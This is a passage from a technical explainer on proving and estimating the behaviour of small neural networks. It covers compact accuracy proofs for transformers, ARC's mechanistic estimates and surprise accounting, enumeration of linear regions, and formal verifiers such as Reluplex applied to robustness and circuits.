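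The trick is to subtract from g its average for each y and add that average to f. These averages are 11 and 0.5, so the smallest value of f plus the average is 1.5, which occurs when y is 2. What remains of g is its deviation from the average, which is never below −1. The new bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This is lower than the true minimum, but it is positive, so it proves that the network picks the right answer. The trick works well when g depends mostly on y and only slightly on z, and the researchers knew from studying the network which quantities had this property. It raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

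Some variants also simplify the attention table. A singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of simple pieces, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and ranks the pieces by size. In the attention table, the largest piece is about 620 times the size of the next. Its column is nearly constant and its row rises steadily with the number attended to, which matches the rule "attend to larger numbers". The 128 numbers in this column and row can therefore replace the table's 4,096, provided the proof allows for the error. A simple error allowance based on the decomposition alone gave a certified accuracy of 28.4%. A more careful allowance, based on how much the entries vary within each row, gave 67.5%. For the direct table, the same improvement raised the certified accuracy from about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences to 63.3% of them.

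The table below gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention table | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |

### Do shorter proofs show more understanding?

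The last column gives Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. They divide the network into parts that the proof explains and parts that it treats as black boxes. For each black box, they count how many numbers it would take to specify an arbitrary function with the same inputs and outputs. A black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers counts as 128 dimensions, two for each input.

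Brute force treats the whole network as one black box that takes any of 64^4 sequences and returns a score for each of 64 answers. Specifying that box requires 64^4 × 64 = 2^30 numbers, or about a billion. The cubic proof treats the five tables as black boxes, with 12,800 entries in total, which rounds to 2^14. These figures measure how much a proof has to check case by case, not how much information the network contains. The network's 8,320 weights describe it completely, yet even the cubic proof leaves 12,800 dimensions unexplained.

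Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs and found that the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They concluded that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding.

The first half of that claim has good support. Writing the cubic proof required knowing how the network splits into separate tables, and the sub-cubic proofs give useless bounds unless they also use the facts about attention and copying. The researchers also got stuck where their understanding was incomplete. They couldn't explain how the 32-value vectors carry enough information to copy 64 different numbers, and they found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying table.

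The correlation is weaker evidence. A proof has to do arithmetic on everything it checks case by case, so proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions would tend to rise together regardless of how well anyone understood the model. One hundred of the 102 proofs are also variations on a single design. The big differences in the table are between the brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. The pattern does not hold within the sub-cubic group, where simplifying the attention table halves the number of unexplained dimensions but makes the proof slightly longer.

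A separate test compared proofs of the same length to see whether a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. The explanation treats the attention table as a single column times a single row, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds were higher for the networks it fit better. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. In networks trained on longer sequences or more numbers, it accounted for between 22% and 42%. Across all the proofs, however, those that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds, because the proofs that use the most also compress the most. A good bound is therefore evidence of good understanding only in comparison with other proofs of similar length.

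This task gives little support to the second half of the claim, that shorter proofs provide understanding. The proofs do show, for example, that the last number has little influence through the direct table, because replacing every row of that table with the average row barely changes the bound. But the researchers already knew that the direct table was unimportant, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

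### Compounding structureless error

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Replacing the table with its largest piece causes only a small error. Simplifying each of the four matrices first, without ever multiplying them out in full, would save more work. The error in each matrix is also small, but the resulting bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the certified accuracy becomes trivial.

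Errors with no pattern mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they will. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If every term has an error of size 1, the total error is typically about 5.7 (the square root of 32) when the signs are random, and 32 when they all agree. Multiplying four matrices involves three such steps, so the worst case can be about 180 times the typical one. Multiplying the matrices and checking the result could rule out the worst case, but the proof is meant to avoid that computation.

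Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless error and consider it a key obstacle to the approach. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel. If so, a researcher could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof of its accuracy. They suggest that average-case estimates might replace worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, describes its own work on verifying networks with mathematical explanations in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

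### Longer sequences and other distributions

Brute force can check the short proofs for four numbers, but it is infeasible for 20. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers and reused the cubic proof. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20. These results are theorems about every possible sequence of the given length, including all 64^20 sequences of 20 numbers. They still apply only to sequences of one fixed length, and the researchers had to train separate networks for each length.

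All these bounds assume that every sequence is equally likely. A certified accuracy of 95.31% means that the proof leaves up to 4.69% of the sequences uncertified. Another source of inputs might draw mainly from those, perhaps because its numbers are usually close together, and then the bound would guarantee very little. If the new source makes no sequence more than c times as likely as before, the error rate is at most c × 4.69%. This guarantees nothing once c reaches about 21, or about 3.4 for the sub-cubic proof, which leaves 29.8% uncertified.

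The full proof divides the sequences into groups and bounds the accuracy in each, so reweighting the groups gives a valid bound for any distribution over the same sequences. Gross and colleagues suggest using this against adversaries, whose inputs may come from an unknown distribution. However, an adversary who can choose any sequence will choose one that the proof doesn't certify, so only a bound of 100% would guarantee the right answer every time.

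### Modular addition and groups

The networks for finding a maximum have no feedforward layers, which are harder to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in the fixed-attention networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. Zhong and colleagues had established what the feedforward layer in these networks computes by running it on every input, and Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how the layer computes it.

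Their answer is that the layer estimates the area under a curve, much as a student does by adding up thin rectangles. Each ReLU unit supplies one rectangle. Its phase φ, the shift of its wave, fixes where the rectangle stands, and its weights determine the width. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral, which for a frequency k is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

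taken over a full circle of phases. The right-hand side is the score the network needs for answer c.

The slope of the relevant part of this curve is never more than 2, so the error of each rectangle can be bounded using only its width and position. A single pass through the units therefore bounds the error for every a, b and c. In the main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%.

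The researchers count any bound below 100% as meaningful, which is a generous standard. They checked 151 networks and found 100 in which every unit used the same frequency for input and output. The layer's error was small in most of those 100, and the median bound for that group was 40%. A naive calculation already gives 85%, so understanding the layer roughly halved the bound. The rest of the gap is a version of structureless error. The rectangles' overestimates in one place partly cancel their underestimates next to it, and nobody has found a quick way to calculate by how much.

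The project produced a new insight from studying the scores rather than from the proof. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in the main network's scores and the pizza formula for only 86%, even though the layer uses the pizza method. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score precisely when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, which is where the pizza method fails.

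Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. In their main task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier groups had proposed different algorithms for the same networks. Chughtai and colleagues thought the networks multiplied matrices that represent the rearrangements, while Stander and colleagues thought each unit sorted the rearrangements into sets called cosets and treated all members of a set alike.

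Wu and colleagues found that each unit belongs to a circuit built on a small set of vectors, and that each rearrangement permutes the vectors in that set. In one common case, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. An ideal network built this way has the same margin between right and wrong answers for all 14,400 pairs, so running it on one pair is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones and certifies every pair for which the margin is larger than this bound.

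The researchers trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed turned out not to fit the researchers' explanation. Some lacked part of the expected set of units, and in others a vector that should have been constant varied from unit to unit. Among the 55 networks without these faults, the average certified accuracy was 91.7%. This is much better evidence that proofs can provide understanding, because the failed proofs led the researchers to networks they had wrongly thought they understood. Brute force did not reveal these faults, because the networks' accuracy was essentially perfect.

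The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues point out that the cosets are really there and someone might find a less wasteful way to turn them into a proof, so a useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, though a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Successful interventions seem to be only weak evidence for an explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them on a network for which that explanation can't be right.

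### Larger models

Each of these proofs required people to study one kind of network on one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers of a language model as combinations of a few "features". The paper gives a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, and tests parts of the recipe on models including one with 33 million parameters that was trained to write simple stories.

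The recipe gives meaningful bounds within a single feedforward layer, but it doesn't yet give a useful bound for a whole model. It tracks the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer. If a layer can multiply a difference by at most K, the gap after it is at most K times the gap before, plus any new error from that layer. With ten layers that could each double a difference, an early error might grow about a thousandfold, and the proof has to allow for that growth even if it doesn't happen.

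Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit in one middle layer, 63% of the crosscoder's benefit to the model's performance survived, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty should make future proofs easier, but the description still gets worse with depth and recovers only 13% of the last layer's contribution.

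Other researchers have made narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies the separate blocks of a pre-trained transformer on a chosen set of prompts, which is much weaker than bounding the model's accuracy over all inputs. The related-work survey in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes proof and verification methods as confined to small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated domain. The researchers first searched trained networks for suitable circuits, and when that failed, they built networks whose circuits they could check.

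## The second-largest number: counting linear regions

Networks that add or find a maximum take whole numbers from a fixed range as input, so all their possible inputs can be listed, even if there are too many to run. This is impossible for networks that take real numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some of them take real numbers as input. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

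The networks studied longest are recurrent. They read a sequence of n numbers and give the position of the second largest, so for 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 the answer is the first position. A network with d hidden units starts with a hidden vector h(0) of zeros and updates it once for each number:

h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + u x(t))

Here x(t) is the number at step t, u is a list of d weights, and W is a table with d rows and d columns. After the last number, another table, with n rows and d columns, turns h(n) into a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the answer.

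There are infinitely many possible sequences, but each of the d units is either on or off at each of the n steps, so there are at most 2^(dn) linear regions. Within each region, the scores are linear functions of the inputs.

### Six formulas for every pair of numbers

The network for two numbers has two hidden units and ten weights. Its inputs are x and then y, and the second largest is the smaller of the two. The trained network gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong when x and y come from a standard normal distribution.

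A version that ARC built by hand makes the method easy to see. One unit reads each number with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, so call them the plus unit and the minus unit. After x, they hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the difference between these is always x. The remaining weights, all +1 or −1, combine that difference with y:

- plus unit = ReLU(y − x)
- minus unit = ReLU(x − y)

Only the unit for the right answer ends above zero. For the input 2 and then 1, the minus unit ends at 1 and the plus unit at 0, so the network chooses the second position. This network is right for every pair of different numbers.

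Training found weights with the same signs but different sizes. Multiplying everything that enters a unit by a positive number, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs. One can therefore rescale the trained network so that it also reads its inputs with weights +1 and −1. The four weights in W are then −a, b, c and −d, where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. Working through the two steps gives the final values of the units:

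- If x is positive, plus = ReLU(y − ax) and minus = ReLU(cx − y).
- If x is negative, plus = ReLU(y − bx) and minus = ReLU(dx − y).

The margin is the score for y's position minus the score for x's position. It equals q × (minus unit) − p × (plus unit), where p and q are positive sums of output weights. The network is right if the margin is positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. The two units are never both off, so there are three regions for each sign of x.

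| x | y | Margin | Coefficient of x compared with that of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above cx | p(ax − y) | Smaller |
| Positive | Between ax and cx | (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y | Almost equal |
| Positive | Below ax | q(cx − y) | Larger |
| Negative | Above dx | p(bx − y) | Larger |
| Negative | Between bx and dx | (pb + qd)x − (p + q)y | Almost equal |
| Negative | Below bx | q(dx − y) | Smaller |

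In four of the regions, the network can't make a mistake. For example, if x is positive and y is above cx, then y is larger than both x and ax, because c is at least 1 and a is at most 1. The margin is therefore negative, as it should be. Similar arguments work for the other three regions, and none of the arguments depends on the exact values of the weights.

The line x = y runs through the other two regions, so the network has to compare numbers there that may be very close. It does this correctly only if x and y have equal coefficients in the margin. For positive x, this requires pa + qc = p + q. The individual weights can vary as long as the excess of c over 1 balances the shortfall of a below 1. Training achieved this balance to within about 1 part in 2^11 (2,048) in both regions.

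The error rate follows from geometry. The network changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it is wrong for pairs between this line and x = y. Each of the two regions between the lines spans an angle of about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, so together they span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Since a full turn is 2π radians, the chance of an error is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

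This calculation covers pairs that nobody has run through the network, and it shows where the mistakes are. If x is 1, the network can go wrong only when y is within about 0.0005 of 1. The result doesn't extend to three numbers, because the network has only two output positions.

### Estimates and how to grade them

ARC calls the figure of 1 in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from examples. Unlike the worst-case proofs for the largest of the four numbers, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to guarantee anything, so it can rely on the assumption that small errors will mostly cancel. It can also be very poor, since 10% is a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy of a network that has to choose among ten positions, even before any analysis.

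For a network trained to reduce a loss, ARC regards an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of that loss. These examples use accuracy in place of the loss because the two are closely related. There are two ways to grade an estimate.

One way to judge an estimation method is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The six formulas do very well on this test because they need only a handful of operations, while 13,000 random pairs would contain about one mistake on average, and measuring the error rate accurately would take tens of thousands of runs. Since an estimate for one network could be close by luck, one can add random noise to the weights, make an estimate for each altered network and average the squared errors. Averaging over separately trained networks is better but takes more computation.

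ARC makes the bold conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, also at ARC, point out that if this is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

The other grade is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs 1 bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2^11 costs 11. The total includes the surprising facts used in the explanation and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once one has the explanation. The two-number network's tally is:

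- 0 bits for rescaling the units, since this works for any weights.
- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 0 bits for deducing the form of the six formulas, which follows from those checks.
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the line x = y.
- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2^11 in each of the other two regions.

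The remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact, so the total is around 40 bits. It could arguably be 36, because the 14 bits already cover the sizes of a, b, c and d, and those sizes determine the four comparisons that were counted as another 4 bits.

On this account, a network is fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training selects unusual weights from a vast number of ordinary ones, and a good explanation shouldn't leave the network looking more unlikely than that selection can account for. ARC argues that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits is about right. This is plausible, but no independent count of the optimisation bits supports it.

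The explanation of the two-number network is close to brute force, since it checks one region at a time. ARC accepts it as full understanding of this network but would reject the same kind of explanation for much deeper ones. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and each region needs its own checks. The optimisation bits can't grow that fast, because they can never exceed the bits needed to store the weights. At 32 bits per weight, a network with 432 weights takes 13,824 bits. If each region added even one bit of surprise, a list of 14,000 regions would contain more surprise than training could have put there. The list would describe the network correctly, but it would treat many facts that presumably have a common cause as separate accidents.

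### From 32 weights to 432

The network for three numbers has four hidden units and 32 weights and gets 98.5% of sequences right. Each unit can be on or off at each of three steps, so there are up to 2^12 = 4,096 patterns, and ARC no longer considers a pure region-by-region check good enough.

The researchers looked for approximate symmetries instead. If two sets of regions are nearly mirror images, one calculation can serve for both, which saves arithmetic and lets the researchers count the surprising facts only once. They produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The researchers think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than they were for the two-number network. What they learned also let them build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

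The network for ten numbers has 16 hidden units, 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%. Its units switch 160 times in the course of a sequence, so listing regions is hopeless. ARC looked for units that compute something recognisable and found a pair, numbers 2 and 4, that keep track of the largest number so far. Leaving out some small weights, and after rescaling, their updates are:

- new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
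- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Suppose the sequence begins 0.8, 0.3, 1.5. Unit 4 first becomes 0.8. At the next step, the 0.8 moves to unit 2, and unit 4 falls to 0 because 0.3 is not larger than 0.8. When 1.5 arrives, unit 2 stays at 0.8 and unit 4 becomes 0.7, the amount by which 1.5 exceeds 0.8. The two units always add up to the largest number so far, or to 0 if every number has been negative.

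Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Unit 6 holds the same gap but excludes the previous number from the maximum, and unit 1 instead excludes the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums help with this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

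The researchers extended the idea to build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. It needs 22 hidden units, but the trained network has only 16, and they could not match most of those to units in their own network. Most of the other 11 trained units have dense connections, so they are harder to describe in isolation than units 2 and 4. The small weights omitted from the descriptions also matter more as the units become more complicated.

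None of this yields a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling ten thousand random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC says a mechanistic method that matched this would be a major research breakthrough, and has made finding one a public challenge.

Readers soon tried the ten-number network themselves, and one found that four units closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in those units' activations, and about 95% in some subsets of the data. But the reader had not examined ten other units and didn't know how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number, which it has to output.

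Another reader, Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the accuracy rose to 100%. Disabling almost any unit did great damage, so an explanation can ignore few of them. With only two numbers left, the hidden vector moves along a spiral from step to step, and the output table converts the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

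When another commenter asked for an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights, Keane went back to linear regions. After the network reads a large number, its units switch on and off in a fairly stable order. For each pair of positions, one can then multiply the later steps into a single matrix. This makes the two-number case much simpler, but it can't account for the 95.3%. If the network is always right when the other eight numbers are zero, its mistakes must come from those eight numbers, which the simplified account leaves out.

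### Listing regions in larger networks

Other researchers have written general programs for listing regions. The largest enumeration in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) covered over 100 million regions in networks that classify small images of handwritten characters. The networks had two hidden layers of up to 15 units each.

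The method works one layer at a time. Each unit in the first layer divides the space of possible images in two along a flat boundary, where the unit switches between on and off. Within each of the resulting regions, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of the image, so the second layer's units also have flat boundaries there and divide the region further. For each proposed on/off pattern, a linear program (a standard method for finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities) either finds an image with that pattern or shows that none exists.

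The running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, and adding two units to each layer multiplied both by about ten. In one network with two layers of 15 units, each of the 32,768 possible first-layer patterns took 43 seconds on average. The total was nearly 400 hours of computing, which took about four hours when Drammis and colleagues divided it among 99 processes. At the same rate of growth, two layers of 35 units would have about 10^18 regions.

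The lists did show that networks with more regions were more accurate, and that the second layer tended to divide first-layer regions into more pieces when more units were on in them. But these patterns concern how the regions are arranged and don't explain which features of a handwritten letter the network uses. A complete list is more useful for checking a stated property over a continuous set of inputs, which solvers can sometimes do without listing every region.

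One can also arrange the regions as a decision tree, in which each level tests whether one unit is on and each branch ends in a linear formula. For the two-number network, the tree would first test whether x is positive. If so, it would test whether y is above ax and whether y is below cx, and the results would determine which formula in the table applies. Because each unit adds a level, a full tree can double in size with every unit.

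*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building only the branches that training examples reach. The resulting tree gives the same outputs as the network, up to rounding, on any input that follows one of those branches. An input with a new on/off pattern needs a new branch. The conversion also works for recurrent networks, where each unit needs a separate level at each step. A tree for the ten-number network would therefore have 160 levels before its outputs.

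In tests on small tables of data, the running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about the 19th power for an older exact method. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The modest growth is less impressive because the tree can't have more branches than there are training examples, and one of the data sets, a collection of iris measurements, contains only 150 flowers.

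Even a small tree of this kind can be hard to read. A typical hand-made decision tree tests one feature at a time, but each test here compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are hard to interpret directly, and use them to calculate how much each input feature contributes to the output.

### Estimates without regions

For large networks, the alternative is to track the overall distribution of the activations instead of individual regions. For example, if the input to a single ReLU has a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from ten thousand samples would take far more computation and would typically give an answer within about 0.006 of the exact value.

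*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) extends this to whole feedforward networks. It describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and updates the cumulants through the network, using an exact rule at each matrix multiplication and a polynomial approximation at each layer of ReLUs. The means in the last layer are the estimate of the expected output.

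For a given depth and accuracy, the time sampling takes grows with the square of the network's width. Wu and colleagues prove that the time for their best method grows only in proportion to the width, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The proof is for polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks with layers of 256 units. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller in those with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

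The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with the same budget would almost always find no such event and give an estimate of zero. Wu and colleagues are most interested in rare events because a network can't learn to avoid a rare but disastrous output that never occurs during training.

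All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the method's guarantees hold only for random networks. They also don't know whether any method can match sampling as networks become very deep, or when a narrow network has to be estimated very precisely. The ten-number network has only 16 units, applies them ten times in a row, and is accurate because it was trained, so the result for wide random networks doesn't solve the problem ARC posed.

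In the blog post *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, an entrant in an estimation competition, reports that sampling was still the best approach in the competition's first phase. Other entrants may have found something better.

### Is a good estimate an explanation?

Most people who ask for an explanation of a network want to understand it better. An algorithm could print "95.3%" after a long calculation on the weights without helping anyone do that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that its explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because they are meant to be used by another algorithm. The *AlgZoo* post likewise describes the approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability".

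The success with random networks makes the objection stronger. Those networks have learned nothing, so they contain no algorithm to discover, yet the cumulant method estimates their outputs very well. The method would follow exactly the same steps for any other network with the same layout. One could reply that a random network needs no explanation, because training has not selected it for anything and surprise accounting counts only what selection has to explain. That reply is consistent, but it moves "explanation" further from its ordinary meaning.

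Two networks can also have the same average accuracy but fail on different inputs, as the clock and pizza methods of addition would if each had only one circle to work with. The six formulas for the two-number network give its error rate, the pairs it gets wrong, and the balance between weights that keeps those pairs rare. A person can follow the formulas, and they would be a good explanation even if nobody had calculated the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

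Requiring a numerical estimate is still useful. The leave-one-out maximums seem to explain the ten-number network convincingly, and the hand-built version shows that the idea works. Without the requirement, it would be easy to stop there and overlook the 11 units that nobody has explained. The spiral account is also attractive, but it predicts 100% accuracy, and the network reaches 95.3%.

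## Image classifiers: circuits proved to agree over a region of inputs

A formal verifier is a program that checks whether a stated property holds for every input in a continuous set, dividing the problem into cases only when it has to. Verifiers are useful for image classifiers because testing can't cover every image close to even a single example.

An image of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels (28 by 28), each with one of 256 brightness levels from 0 to 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, it can take up to five values, so the image has up to 5^784, or about 10^548, versions. A person would hardly notice the differences. A network that classifies a million of these versions correctly may still misclassify others, and people who search for such failures often find them.

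### How a verifier works

A verifier checks a property of a network by searching for a counterexample, which is an allowed input that breaks the property. It expresses the allowed inputs, the network's arithmetic and the opposite of the property as constraints on a set of unknown numbers. If no numbers satisfy all the constraints, the property holds for every allowed input. If some numbers do, they include a counterexample.

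Most of these constraints are linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly. The ReLUs make the problem hard, because n of them allow up to 2^n on/off combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a verifier can rule out most combinations by calculating bounds on each unit.

For example, the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1, the verifier looks for an x in that range that makes y greater than 1.5.

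1. It bounds each layer in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't rule out a failure, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together.
2. It splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x lies between 0 and 1. The second unit then receives a number no greater than 0 and gives 0, so y lies between 0 and 1.
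3. If the first unit is off, x lies between −1 and 0. Only the second unit contributes, and y again lies between 0 and 1.

Neither case allows y to reach 1.5, so the proof is complete. If we had claimed that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have left a linear problem, y = x with x above 0.9. The verifier could have returned x = 0.95 as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

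Modern verifiers can often avoid splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, first among 13 tools. It adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds and splits the problem when the bounds are still too loose.

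### Collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to check prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers were considering 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes two speeds, two angles and the distance to the other aircraft as inputs, and scores five possible instructions, including "clear of conflict". Earlier certification had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults in situations that were not simulated.

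Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. It starts with values that may violate some ReLU constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never give "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. For another property, they found a counterexample in one network, which confirmed a discrepancy simulations had already revealed between the network and the lookup table. Some checks ran out of time.

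A few inequalities can describe "another aircraft directly ahead", so these proofs cover broad and meaningful sets of situations. Nobody knows how to write similar inequalities for "all pictures of a seven". Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image in a small neighbourhood of one chosen image.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five input points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by 0.1. They also defined global robustness, which requires any two inputs that are close together to get similar outputs. Checking this requires comparing two copies of the network over the whole input domain, which they managed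 only for small networks.

### Two ways to certify a circuit

These proofs concern outputs and don't show how a network produces them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies verifiers to circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating all the other components, which means replacing their activations with zeros or other values. This is also called patching.

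Testing a circuit on a few inputs can be misleading. In the two-unit network, suppose the circuit is the first unit, with the second set to 0. The circuit matches the network at x = 0.1 and x = 0.3, but at x = −0.1 the network gives 0.1 and the circuit gives 0. A claim that they agree to within 0.05 would therefore pass both tests but be false for some inputs within 0.2 of x = 0.1.

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it stays close to the network throughout a region. Let f(z) be the network's output for an image z, and let c(z) be the circuit's output when the other components have fixed values. For every z in the region, the circuit must satisfy

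|c(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. The region consists of neighbourhoods of selected images, in which each pixel may change by up to ε. To check the condition, the researchers feed the same image to the network and to a copy of the circuit, and ask the verifier for an image on which the two differ by more than δ.

Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never normally has. Patching robustness avoids this by giving the components outside the circuit the values they would have in the full network on a single image from the neighbourhood. The circuit's input image stays fixed, and the output must stay within δ of the original whichever neighbourhood image supplies the values.

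This second condition is easy to meet when the neighbourhood is small, because the replacement values are then almost the same as the originals. At a radius of zero, even an empty circuit would pass. The size of a certified circuit therefore depends on the chosen radius as well as the network. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average certified circuit grew from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. One search that required both types of robustness returned an empty circuit, which the researchers left out of their results.

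### Removing components

The main algorithm starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer, checking one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit would still meet the condition without it. The component stays if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of splitting time, which is usually limited to 45 seconds. Because of these timeouts, a certified circuit may include components that it doesn't need.

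Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for a minimal circuit:

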